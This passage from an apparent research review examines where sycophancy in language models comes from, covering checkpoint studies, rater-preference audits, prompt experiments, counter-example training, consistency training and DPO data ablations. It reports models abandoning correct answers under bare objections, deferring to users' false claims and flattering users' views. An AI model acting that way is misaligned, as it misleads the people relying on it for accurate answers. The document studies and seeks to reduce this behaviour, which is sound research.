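The flip rate falls from 60% to 20%, even though the user now has more influence. On the second question, the base model's probability for its own answer falls from 2.2 times that of the suggested answer to 0.3 times, so its answer changes. The descendant's ratio falls proportionally much further, from 24.5 to 1.2, but its answer stays the same because the ratio is still above 1. A benchmark that counted only changed answers would wrongly suggest that post-training had made the model less sycophantic.

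The real models showed a similar pattern. The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages (OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), all with seven or eight billion parameters. Post-training made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, although accuracy on most of the question sets rose by only a few points. The post-trained models flipped less often than their base models but were no harder to push. To compare checkpoints fairly, the researchers sorted the questions by gap₀ and compared checkpoints where their leads were equal.

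Yao and colleagues also varied who made the suggestion. Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They ran ten such comparisons for each lineage and dataset. In 196 of the 200 cases, the suggestion that had more influence on the base model also had more influence on its released descendant. They conclude that deference comes from pretraining and that post-training mostly rescales it.

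Much of the effect in base models, however, may come from the mere mention of an option rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which answer is correct, but it had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. In the base models, the unreliable stranger's claim had about the same effect as this bare mention. The user's own opinion added roughly one unit of log-odds, so the base models did have a weak form of deference. Post-training raised the added effect of the user's and professor's opinions to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it about the same in the Llama lineage.

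The pattern was different for capitulation, which the researchers tested by replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" after the model had answered. They could measure it in only three base models, because OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter. Those three gave up at most 20% of their correct answers at every level of certainty, except for Qwen2.5 on the questions it was least sure of. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held with low certainty and between 6% and 52% of those they held with the highest certainty.

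When the user's reply named a wrong option instead, the post-trained models adopted it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, it changed their answers on 12–52%. Most of the models abandoned answers they were confident in almost as often as answers they were unsure of. This looks more like compliance than a reassessment of the evidence, which should change confident answers less often.

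Yao and colleagues removed one confound from their comparison of training stages by running every checkpoint both as plain text and in a chat format. The format neither created nor removed the behaviours. The data and the objective still changed together between stages, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of a training recipe produces which property. The stages also had no consistent effect, since capitulation peaked at SFT in Tülu 3 and fell during preference training, but grew at every stage in OLMo-2.

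These results seem to contradict those of Yang and colleagues, since both studies use Llama 3.1 as the base model. The model kept nearly all of its firm answers under a bare objection but scored 59% on SycEval for abandoning correct answers. The rebuttals probably account for much of the difference, because SycEval's rebuttals include justifications and citations. Llama's base model also switched about half the time when Yao and colleagues named an alternative. Whether a model capitulates before post-training therefore depends partly on what the user says. In both studies, Tülu 3 capitulated less after preference training than before it.

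### 741 checkpoints

A rise between two released stages could have happened at any point between them. Huang and Cai narrowed this down with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, 504 of them from within pretraining. In one item, a user confesses to putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai insert a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable". The capitulation score is the rate at which the model abandons that verdict after an opposing opinion, minus the rate after a neutral remark.

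At the end of its first pretraining phase, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the inserted verdict about 46% of the time after the neutral remark alone. Subtracting this rate keeps much of that instability from being mistaken for sycophancy.

OLMo-3's capitulation score jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when its developers added data containing instructions. The new data are a plausible cause, since much less changes over 2,000 steps than over a whole stage. But K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first available pretraining checkpoint and showed no lasting trend afterward. Apertus 8B's score stayed low throughout pretraining, even though the pretraining text included instruction-style material, and then rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during SFT. Some exposure to instructions is evidently not enough to produce the jump in every model.

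Across 29 lineages, the released model's score differed from its base model's by a median of 0.11, in either direction, so in most of these lineages post-training adjusted an existing tendency. Post-training had a larger effect on which questions the model gave way on. After an opposing opinion about the peanut cookies, the rate at which Hermes-3 abandoned the verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while the rate for Meta's own assistant, built on the same Llama base, rose only from 49% to 60%.

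Huang and Cai checked whether earlier checkpoints could predict this pattern in the released Tülu-3 8B, beyond what its behaviour without pressure predicted. The model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a sibling model from the same base removed only 19%. Pretraining cannot explain differences between models that share a base, but these models also received different data, objectives and amounts of training afterwards, so Huang and Cai do not attribute the pattern to any one part of training.

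### What raters' labels reward

Checkpoints show when a behaviour appears, but not what in the training data caused it. Researchers can also check the preference labels to see whether raters chose the more agreeable response.

The 15,000 comparisons that Sharma and colleagues examined came from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted the model

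P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1 if response A shows more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. The weight αᵢ measures how much that feature influences raters when the other features are equal. The function σ turns the sum into a probability.

This simple model predicted 71.3% of the held-out choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. The strongest features changed the chance of being preferred by only about 6 percentage points, and raters favoured truthful responses as well as ones that matched the user's beliefs. The model controls only for the 23 listed features. If agreeable responses also tended to be better in some way that GPT-4 was not asked about, the estimated effect of agreement would include the effect of that difference.

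In a separate test, the researchers wrote responses to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher in 45% of cases. Crowd-workers also became less reliable at choosing the explained correction as the misconceptions got harder. Raters may therefore reward sycophancy because they can't tell that the agreeable answer is wrong, even if they don't like flattery.

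The regression does not separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated them in hh-rlhf and two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two models' answers, and Community Alignment collects judgments from people in five countries. The gap in the table is how much more often raters chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one, with agreeableness scored by a language model.

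| Dataset | Equally agreeable | Gap, all comparisons | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 39.6% | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The researchers doubt the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter, because the overall gaps are modest and often widest where agreement is appropriate. The Chatbot Arena results support that doubt less well, since voters there favoured agreement by 23.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, a wider margin than for valid facts. The researchers suggest that the setting matters, because Arena voters pick a favourite on an open website, while annotators elsewhere follow instructions about values. Training on Arena votes may therefore push a model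 towards sycophancy much more strongly than training on Community Alignment.

The strength of this push is unknown because Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of these labels. They did train one against automated judges, but that tests a different source of reward. The same labels can have very different effects depending on how a developer uses them. Rearranging the formula for DPO's implicit reward gives π(y) = π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β). Training therefore multiplies the odds of an agreeable response over a correcting one by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards.

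If raters choose the agreeable response 56% of the time, Δr is about 0.24. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, a model that agreed with 10% of mistaken claims before training would agree with 12% of them afterward with β at 1, and with 55% with β at 0.1, a common setting. An audit of the labels would give the same result in both cases.

The responses a model already tends to produce also affect the outcome. Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best. Selecting from more responses reduced mimicry, in which the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But mimicry rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model.

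An audit can also miss a cause by measuring the wrong thing. A search of OLMo 3's preference data for responses that back down would have found few, yet capitulation rose during DPO.

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking at activations instead of wording. For each model, they averaged the difference between its activations when it gave an answer that matched the user's opinion and when it gave the opposite answer. They then measured how far each training dataset moved the model's activations in that direction. On average, SFT and preference examples scored about the same in SmolLM3, preference examples scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3, and SFT examples scored somewhat higher in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model family came from SFT. Since the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, the researchers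 infer that most exposure to sycophancy happened during SFT.

This way of counting exposure assumes that an SFT example and a preference pair teach the model similar amounts, which may not be true. In all three families the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones, so DPO did favour the sycophantic direction. It is also unclear how specific the direction is to sycophancy, because high-scoring examples often contained cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun" and described named people, while low-scoring ones were drier. Yang and colleagues treat the scores as suggestive, not as proof of a cause.

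### Changing only the prompt

A researcher can run a true experiment with little compute by changing the prompt of a finished model. The weights stay the same and the model can answer the same question with and without the change, so the change is the only systematic explanation for a difference between the two answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from five companies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each containing a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. They preceded the message with a one-paragraph profile of that user, a profile of someone else, a long conversation, some combination of these, or nothing.

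Placing the matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. In one control, somebody else's profile changed the rate little, so the mere presence of a profile does not explain the rise. In another, a 32,000-token conversation about mathematics and science lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so a longer prompt does not explain it either.

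Placing that technical conversation between the profile and the message reduced the profile's effect to 3.87 points. Without any profile, conversations with a persona raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the persona was not the user's. This increase is hard to explain as tailoring to the individual, because a stranger's profile had almost no effect. The conversations may have made the exchange more sociable.

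Inappropriate agreement occurred 34.2% of the time when users signalled that they did not want to hear disagreement, and 14.0% of the time when they seemed open to it. This difference is larger than the profile's effect, but it is weaker evidence because the two groups sent different messages.

These results don't identify where the models learned to respond to profiles. GPT-4o Mini and Claude 4.6 Opus differ in pretraining text, assistant examples and rewards, and any of these might explain why the same profiles affected one model so much more than the other. Testing the profiles on a series of checkpoints from one model would at least show when the sensitivity appeared. Yao and colleagues combined the two methods by changing who made a suggestion and repeating the test at every training stage.

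### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

Contamination is a problem for all of the checkpoint evidence. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbot transcripts have spread across the web, where developers collect much of their pretraining text. If preference training made ChatGPT more sycophantic, a base model trained on its transcripts may imitate that sycophancy whenever a prompt resembles a conversation with an assistant. Its own preference training would then add little, because the model would already be about as sycophantic as the reward encourages. Comparing checkpoints would suggest that the sycophancy came from pretraining, although it began with ChatGPT's preference training.

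Contamination is unlikely to explain all deference in base models. In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that pretrained models agreed with users' opinions, too early for much chatbot text to have been in their training data. According to Yao and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found the same in base versions of Google's PaLM, also from 2022, with at least 62 billion parameters. A model can learn from ordinary text to give a professor's claims more weight than an unreliable stranger's. But some early models, such as the OpenAI base models that nostalgebraist tested, did not defer.

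The evidence is mixed on whether model-written text teaches models to capitulate. The base versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, when chatbot text was already common online, yet they mostly kept their answers under a bare objection. Any chatbot transcripts they had seen did not teach them to back down that easily. But OLMo-3's capitulation jumped just as its developers introduced instruction data, and language models write much of this kind of data. Huang and Cai did not test whether the model-written part was responsible.

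The problem is more direct in SFT, where developers deliberately train on other models' responses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models generated a sizable portion of the SFT data they studied, and that those models had been through preference training. As a preliminary check, they scored the Stanford Human Preferences datasets along their sycophancy direction, and these scored lower than both the SFT and the preference data. This gives no sign that human preferences are an especially sycophantic source, but it doesn't test whether preference training had made the frontier models sycophantic before they generated the SFT examples.

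This complicates the argument of Yang and colleagues that developers' choices of data are more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences. A developer did choose to train OLMo 3 on those SFT examples and could have chosen others. But if the examples are sycophantic because raters rewarded some other model for agreeing, human preferences are still indirectly part of the cause.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to train the same base model twice, once with the chatbot transcripts and once with neutral text of the same length and quality in their place. Comparing existing base models from before and after ChatGPT's release would require no new training, but the later models also tend to train on more text, cleaner text, and more mathematics and code.

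## Adding training examples that contradict the behaviour

Perhaps the simplest intervention on sycophancy is to train a finished model a little longer on examples of the opposite behaviour. Wei, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), and later papers still use their method as a baseline.

Wei and colleagues worked with Flan-PaLM, which is Google's PaLM after instruction tuning, a form of SFT. They used models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, including two variants of the 62-billion model. Instruction tuning had raised the share of answers that matched the user's opinion by an average of 26.0% in the smallest model. The researchers suspected that the models learned to follow users' opinions as well as their instructions because nothing in the instruction data distinguished the two.

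### How the counter-examples work

The researchers started from 17 public datasets for language tasks with fixed labels, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They could turn the review "this movie is great" and its label into a true claim (that it "is positive sentiment") or a false one (that it "is not positive sentiment"). They then used a script to generate a user, a professor with a doctorate in linguistics, who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random. The model had to say whether it agreed with the claim, and the correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true. Since the professor was right half the time, the professor's opinion did not help predict the answer.

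The researchers then filtered the data by asking each model about the claims in 100,000 of these examples, without the professor's opinion. If a model answered wrongly, they dropped that example from its training set. They mixed the remaining examples with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and trained each model for 1,000 steps, which took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

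The tests covered questions of opinion about politics, philosophy and language research, and 2,500 absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the extra training, the larger models rejected nearly all of the sums when nobody had expressed a view, but tended to accept them when a professor of mathematics agreed with them. Afterwards, they rejected nearly all of the sums in both cases, although the new training data contained no mathematics. On the opinion questions, agreement with the user fell by 4.7% to 10.0%.

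The smallest model was an exception. After training, it agreed with every false sum, yet it matched users' opinions 8.8% less often. Its accuracy on the bare claims had been little better than chance, so the filter could not have selected claims it could reliably classify.

Wei and colleagues then repeated the training on the three smaller models without the filter. One of the 62-billion-parameter models had been close to perfect on the sums but now answered erratically. The other also did best with the full filter, while the smallest model did badly with or without it.

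### Whether success confirms the hypothesis

The design rests on a hypothesis about the cause, that a sycophantic model has not learned that the truth of a claim is independent of the user's opinion. A little algebra shows why success is weak evidence for it. Let k be the log-odds that a model gives to the correct answer when nobody states an opinion, and let w be the weight it gives to the user. The log-odds of the correct answer are then k + w if the user is right and k − w if the user is wrong. If each happens half the time, the average training loss is

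½ ln(1 + e^(−(k + w))) + ½ ln(1 + e^(−(k − w)))

For any k, this loss is smallest when w = 0. For example, a hypothetical model with k = 3 and w = 4 answers correctly 95% of the time when the user gives no opinion, but only 27% of the time when the user gives a mistaken one. Its average loss is 0.66, and lowering w to 0 would reduce that to 0.05, so training will push w down.

This calculation does not depend on how w came to be 4, so the same counter-examples would lower w whether that value came from pretraining text, SFT examples or raters' preferences.

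Training without the filter made answers erratic, perhaps because the model learned to guess. When a model doesn't know whether claims are true, its own judgement is wrong about as often as it is right, so it can reduce its loss by shrinking k as well as w. The filter's benefit suggests a narrower conclusion, that counter-examples work by letting a model use knowledge it already has. It doesn't show what had been overriding that knowledge. The smallest model's results also suggest that a model can learn to disregard the user without learning anything about truth.

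Because the filter kept only claims that the model judged correctly by itself, the true answer in every remaining example was also the answer the model would have given without the user's opinion. The models might therefore have learned to say what is true whatever the user thinks, or to answer as if the user had expressed no opinion.

### Training a model to match its own answers

Consistency training separates these two lessons because it rewards only the second. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) recorded GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to a set of questions. They then edited each question so that the user suggested a randomly chosen answer, and trained the model to give its original response anyway. They used no labels for the correct answers, so the model also trained on its own mistakes.

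The method still worked. Before training, a user's suggestion of a particular wrong answer raised the rate at which the model chose it by 23 points, and afterwards by only 3. In a control model trained on the same amount of text, taken from its own responses to the plain questions, the increase was 16 points. About a third of the improvement therefore came from further training on the model's own output. The rest required including suggestions in the training data, but not any information about which answers were true.

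Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared several versions of this idea on five Google models. Each training pair consisted of a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt, which added a user's preference for a wrong answer. The researchers trained on these pairs in four ways:

- In output training, the method of Chua and colleagues, the model imitates its own clean response when it sees the wrapped prompt.
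- In activation training, the model's internal state on the wrapped prompt must match its original state on the clean prompt. The loss is the average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖² over all layers and over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share, where h is the current model's activations and h₀ the original model's.
- In DPO, the clean response is the chosen one and the model's response to the wrapped prompt is the rejected one.
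- In stale-data SFT, the model imitates responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo had given to the clean questions.

The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, with its accuracy on the unmodified questions in brackets.

| Model | Before | Output training | Activation training | DPO | Stale-data SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 (61.0) | 61.7 (61.6) | 64.0 (58.6) | 72.0 (60.9) | 61.8 (52.8) |
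| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 (76.9) | 80.0 (78.7) | 82.4 (77.7) | 71.9 (77.2) | 70.3 (77.3) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 (65.9) | 74.0 (66.0) | 73.3 (66.5) | 66.1 (65.3) | 64.0 (65.3) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 (81.4) | 79.5 (82.3) | 80.1 (83.3) | 72.5 (82.9) | 73.0 (79.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 (90.3) | 89.2 (89.1) | 86.7 (87.8) | 73.0 (89.6) | 81.4 (66.4) |

Output training and stale-data SFT are both meant to teach a model to ignore the suggestion, so comparing them isolates the effect of which model wrote the responses. In Gemma 2 27B, the model's own responses raised resistance by 9.6 points, while GPT-3.5's responses had no effect. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5's responses made the model more sycophantic and lowered its accuracy by 24 points. Wei and colleagues could not have found this, because their target responses were a fixed sentence with one letter filled in. The comparison doesn't show which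 property of the stale responses was responsible, however, because GPT-3.5 was both less accurate than Gemini and different in style.

The comparison between output training and activation training is more directly relevant to causes. The two methods gave similar results in most of the models but changed the network differently. In Gemma 3 4B, output training moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, while activation training barely reduced the loss that output training minimises. If two different changes can make a model about equally resistant, neither necessarily reverses whatever made the model sycophantic.

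The smaller differences warrant some caution. Each figure comes from the best run in a search over learning rates, and the published margins of error reflect the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. Chua and colleagues, by contrast, averaged over eight runs.

### Adding a suspected cause instead

All of these experiments add a remedy. Adding a suspected cause tells us more, because a rise in sycophancy would show that the cause can produce it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests warmth, since people who want to stay on good terms often soften unwelcome facts. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, then fine-tuned five models on the results. The warm models' error rates on factual questions were 7.43 points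 higher than the originals', and 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief. About two-thirds of the increase therefore appeared even without a belief to agree with. As a control, three of the models were fine-tuned on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates were between 13 points lower and 3 points higher than the originals'. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning itself did the harm. The warm models' shorter answers don't explain it either, since the effect was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Training for warmth is sufficient to increase sycophancy in these models. But all five were already assistants, and may have learned to associate warmth with agreement long before this experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the association could come from human conversations in which warmth and honesty conflict, or from raters who reward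 warmth over correctness, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between these.

### Transfer to other kinds of influence

Remedies can still provide evidence about causes through their side effects. One of these is transfer, meaning a change in behaviours that the new examples did not cover. Chua and colleagues trained only against suggested answers, a form of deference, and then tested eight other influences on the model, including these:

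| Influence on the answer | Before | Control training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes the question with a wrong answer as an example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks the right answer in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
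| Order in which two responses appear | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Capitulation fell by two-thirds without any training against it. This suggests that deference and capitulation depend on something in common in the finished model, but it doesn't mean that they share an origin, since they can first appear at different stages of training.

That common factor is probably not specific to users, because the influence of the black squares, which convey no one's opinion, also fell by more than half. The training seems to have taught GPT-3.5 to ignore irrelevant features of a prompt in general. This would probably reduce sycophancy whether or not the cause was social, so the reduction is little evidence of whether raters' liking for agreement caused it. However, the model remained nearly as likely to copy a bad argument and was no less swayed by the order of responses.

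The transfer in Wei and colleagues' study may have depended partly on format. The largest improvements were on the questions about language research and on the sums, which both resemble the training template. Improvements were smaller on the philosophy and politics questions, which have a different layout.

### Dose and relapse

Wei and colleagues also varied the proportion of counter-examples. On the sums, a mixture with 16% counter-examples substantially changed the larger models' behaviour, and larger proportions made little difference unless the researchers removed all the instruction data. But on opinion questions, sycophancy kept falling as the proportion rose, with the largest drops at proportions above 66%.

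One kind of sycophancy can explain this difference. In the invented model, halving w from 4 to 2 raises accuracy on sums with a mistaken user from 27% to 73%. An opinion question has no correct answer, so k is near zero and the response depends mostly on the user's view. On these questions, the same change lowers agreement with the user only from 98% to 88%. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on the sums and still defer a good deal where it has no firm view of its own.

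The models' relapse may be more informative about why sycophancy arises. After about 1,000 steps, further training on the mixture gradually made them agree with users' opinions more often again. Wei and colleagues suggest that the counter-examples are simple and don't need many steps to learn. Alternatively, the instruction data in the mixture may have been slowly restoring the habit, since instruction tuning had increased sycophancy in the first place. Training one copy of the model further on counter-examples alone and another on instruction data alone would test this. If only the second copy relapsed, that would be fairly direct evidence that ordinary instruction data can produce sycophancy.

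### Over-correction

A model that has learned that truth is independent of the user's opinion should still agree with users who are right. Wei and colleagues did not check this with correct sums, because their models couldn't reliably recognise correct sums even when no user had given an opinion. Their training data at least did not favour contradicting people, since the professor was right half the time.

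Several later experiments lack this safeguard. In the work of Irpan and colleagues and in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), the wrapped prompts always favour a wrong answer. If the user is always wrong, only the term ln(1 + e^(−(k − w))) remains in the algebra above, and it keeps falling as w drops below zero. Such training therefore rewards moving away from whatever the user suggests, except where the model's own clean answer is the same wrong option. A test in which the user is always wrong can't detect this problem either.

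Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, warn that existing remedies often make models reject correct statements and defend their own errors. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the second effect. After a model answered a question, they either pressed it without evidence to adopt a wrong answer or showed it a reference note supporting the correct one. Yielding is the share of correct answers the model drops under pressure, and updating is the share of wrong answers it corrects after reading the note.

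They then used DPO to train four models to keep correct answers under pressure. In a separate "joint" version, the preference data also included examples of accepting good evidence. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test questions | Yielding, pressure data only | Updating, pressure data only | Yielding, joint data | Updating, joint data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
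| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact verification | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact verification, training greatly reduced yielding, but the model also lost much of its ability to learn from a document, a loss that a benchmark measuring only yielding would have missed. SFT on the same chosen responses produced similar trade-offs. In Qwen3 8B, which rarely yielded to begin with, the pressure data made yielding more common on all four sets.

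If sycophancy is ordinary updating with too much weight on the user, training on the pressure data should have weakened updating as well, and in two of the four rows it did. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same model components drive both behaviours. The results on obscure facts are a counterexample, because the model became both firmer under pressure and more responsive to evidence.

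The joint data largely prevented the loss on fact verification while keeping four-fifths of the reduction in yielding, so on that task, at least, the stubbornness came from what the pressure data left out. On mathematical reasoning, however, the joint data made Llama yield more, and in Qwen3 they did not improve both behaviours together on three of the four sets.

The response format of a test also affects how much harm a remedy appears to do. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) counts both the wrong answers that models correct when challenged and the right answers they abandon, and finds that the balance depends on how much the models can write before answering. When a model has room to reason, even a challenge that contains no information can lead it to find its own mistake. Training a model to keep its answer whenever it is asked "Are you sure?" would also remove that benefit.

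## Removing, swapping and reversing preference data

Adding corrective examples changes a model's behaviour but does not remove whatever data made it sycophantic. A more direct test is to alter the suspect data and rerun the original training stage, which requires the developer's full recipe. Blank and colleagues used the public recipe for OLMo 3 7B to rerun its DPO stage with parts of the preference data missing, with other models writing the responses, and with the labels reversed.

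They measured capitulation on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. After the model answered correctly, the user objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", without naming another answer. The capitulation rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones, averaged over the 11 objections. In the released checkpoints, it was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage.

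### How delta learning works

Nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs come from delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen response, a weak model writes every rejected one, and nobody judges which is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argued that a model can improve by learning from the difference (the "delta") between two responses, even if it could write a better response than either.

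Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, because the model learned to imitate those responses. But when the researchers used DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, the model learned to write more headings. The average rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings left it close to the original, at 6.1.

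The method also works for general ability. Geng and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model matched the released Tülu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks, although the released model had learned from much stronger models and from about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments. That makes delta learning attractive to developers. But if DPO exaggerates the differences between two models' responses, it may exaggerate unwanted differences too.

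### Changing the subsets and the labels

Blank and colleagues trained one copy of the SFT checkpoint only on OLMo 3's delta pairs, which used Qwen3-32B as the strong model and Qwen3-0.6B as the weak one. They trained another copy only on the GPT-judged pairs, whose responses came from a pool of 23 models. Neither set included the remaining 10,000 pairs, which were longer conversations.

The delta pairs raised capitulation from 12.5% to 38.1%, more than the full dataset did. The judged pairs, the other half of the dataset, raised it to 21.1%, an increase less than half as large as the full dataset's. They may have a weaker version of the same problem, since the judge tends to choose responses from larger models, which are often more sycophantic.

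The researchers then kept the delta pairs but reversed the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses became the chosen ones. Capitulation fell to 0.6%, from 35% with the original labels (38.1% in the paper's appendix). The two training sets contained the same prompts and responses, so the large gap must come from which response the model learned to prefer.

However, the gap overstates how much the original labels add. Compared with the SFT checkpoint, the original labels raised capitulation by about 26 points and the reversed labels lowered it by 12. Only the rise is evidence that the original labels contribute to capitulation, because reversed labels can reduce it whatever its cause.

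### Why the difference between teachers should transfer

Blank and colleagues call the models that write the responses teachers and the model in training the student. They argue that the student learns from the ratio of the teachers' capitulation rates. The reasoning starts from DPO's implicit reward, r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), and can be set out in five steps:

1. For two responses to the same prompt, DPO treats σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) as the probability that y₁ is the chosen one, and changes the policy until this fits the labels. The log-odds that y₁ is the chosen response are therefore r(y₁) − r(y₂).
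2. In delta learning, "chosen" simply means "written by the strong teacher". Let p_C(y) be the probability that this teacher writes y, and p_R(y) the probability that the weak teacher does.
3. For a pair without labels, the odds that the strong teacher wrote y₁ and the weak one y₂, and not the other way round, are p_C(y₁)p_R(y₂) / (p_C(y₂)p_R(y₁)). The logarithm of these odds is ln(p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)) − ln(p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)).
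4. This equals r(y₁) − r(y₂) if r(y) = ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), plus a constant for each prompt. The reward that best fits the labels is therefore a measure of how much more likely the strong teacher is to write the response.
5. Now suppose the prompt is a user's objection, to which the strong teacher capitulates at a rate s_C and the weak teacher at a rate s_R. The reward for capitulating is then ln(s_C/s_R), and the reward for holding firm is ln((1 − s_C)/(1 − s_R)).

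Qwen3-32B capitulates 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time. The reward is therefore about +3.1 for capitulating and −0.1 for holding firm. Reversing the labels changes both signs. So a teacher that usually holds firm can still make its student capitulate more if the other teacher capitulates much less. This would explain how the student reached 38.1%, nearly three times the rate of the teacher it learned to prefer. Llama similarly went from 5.9 headings to 81.1 by learning to prefer three headings over two.

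The fifth step is less secure than the other four. The labels determine the reward only on prompts in the training data, which rarely include a user's objection. For the formula to apply, the student must learn some difference between the teachers from ordinary requests and extend it to objections. The formula also covers every other difference between the teachers, including accuracy, length and formatting, so by itself it doesn't show that a difference in sycophancy causes the student's sycophancy.

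### Sycophantic teachers or large ones?

To test the prediction, Blank and colleagues had nine models from three families rewrite the responses to the delta prompts, then trained 15 new students on different pairs of these teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' capitulation rates accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates (R² = 0.76).

They trained students in both directions for six pairs of teachers. In the table, each teacher's own capitulation rate is in brackets.

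| Larger teacher | Smaller teacher | Student when the larger is chosen | Student when the smaller is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 28.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% | 5.1% |
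| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% | 17.9% |

In five of the six pairs, the student capitulated more when the more sycophantic teacher was the chosen one. The same was true of the larger teacher, also in five of the six pairs. Only two pairs can separate the effect of sycophancy from that of size, because in those the smaller teacher is the more sycophantic one. With the OLMo 2 teachers, the student capitulated 6 points more when the more sycophantic teacher was chosen. With Qwen3 14B and 4B, it capitulated 18 points more when the larger teacher was chosen.

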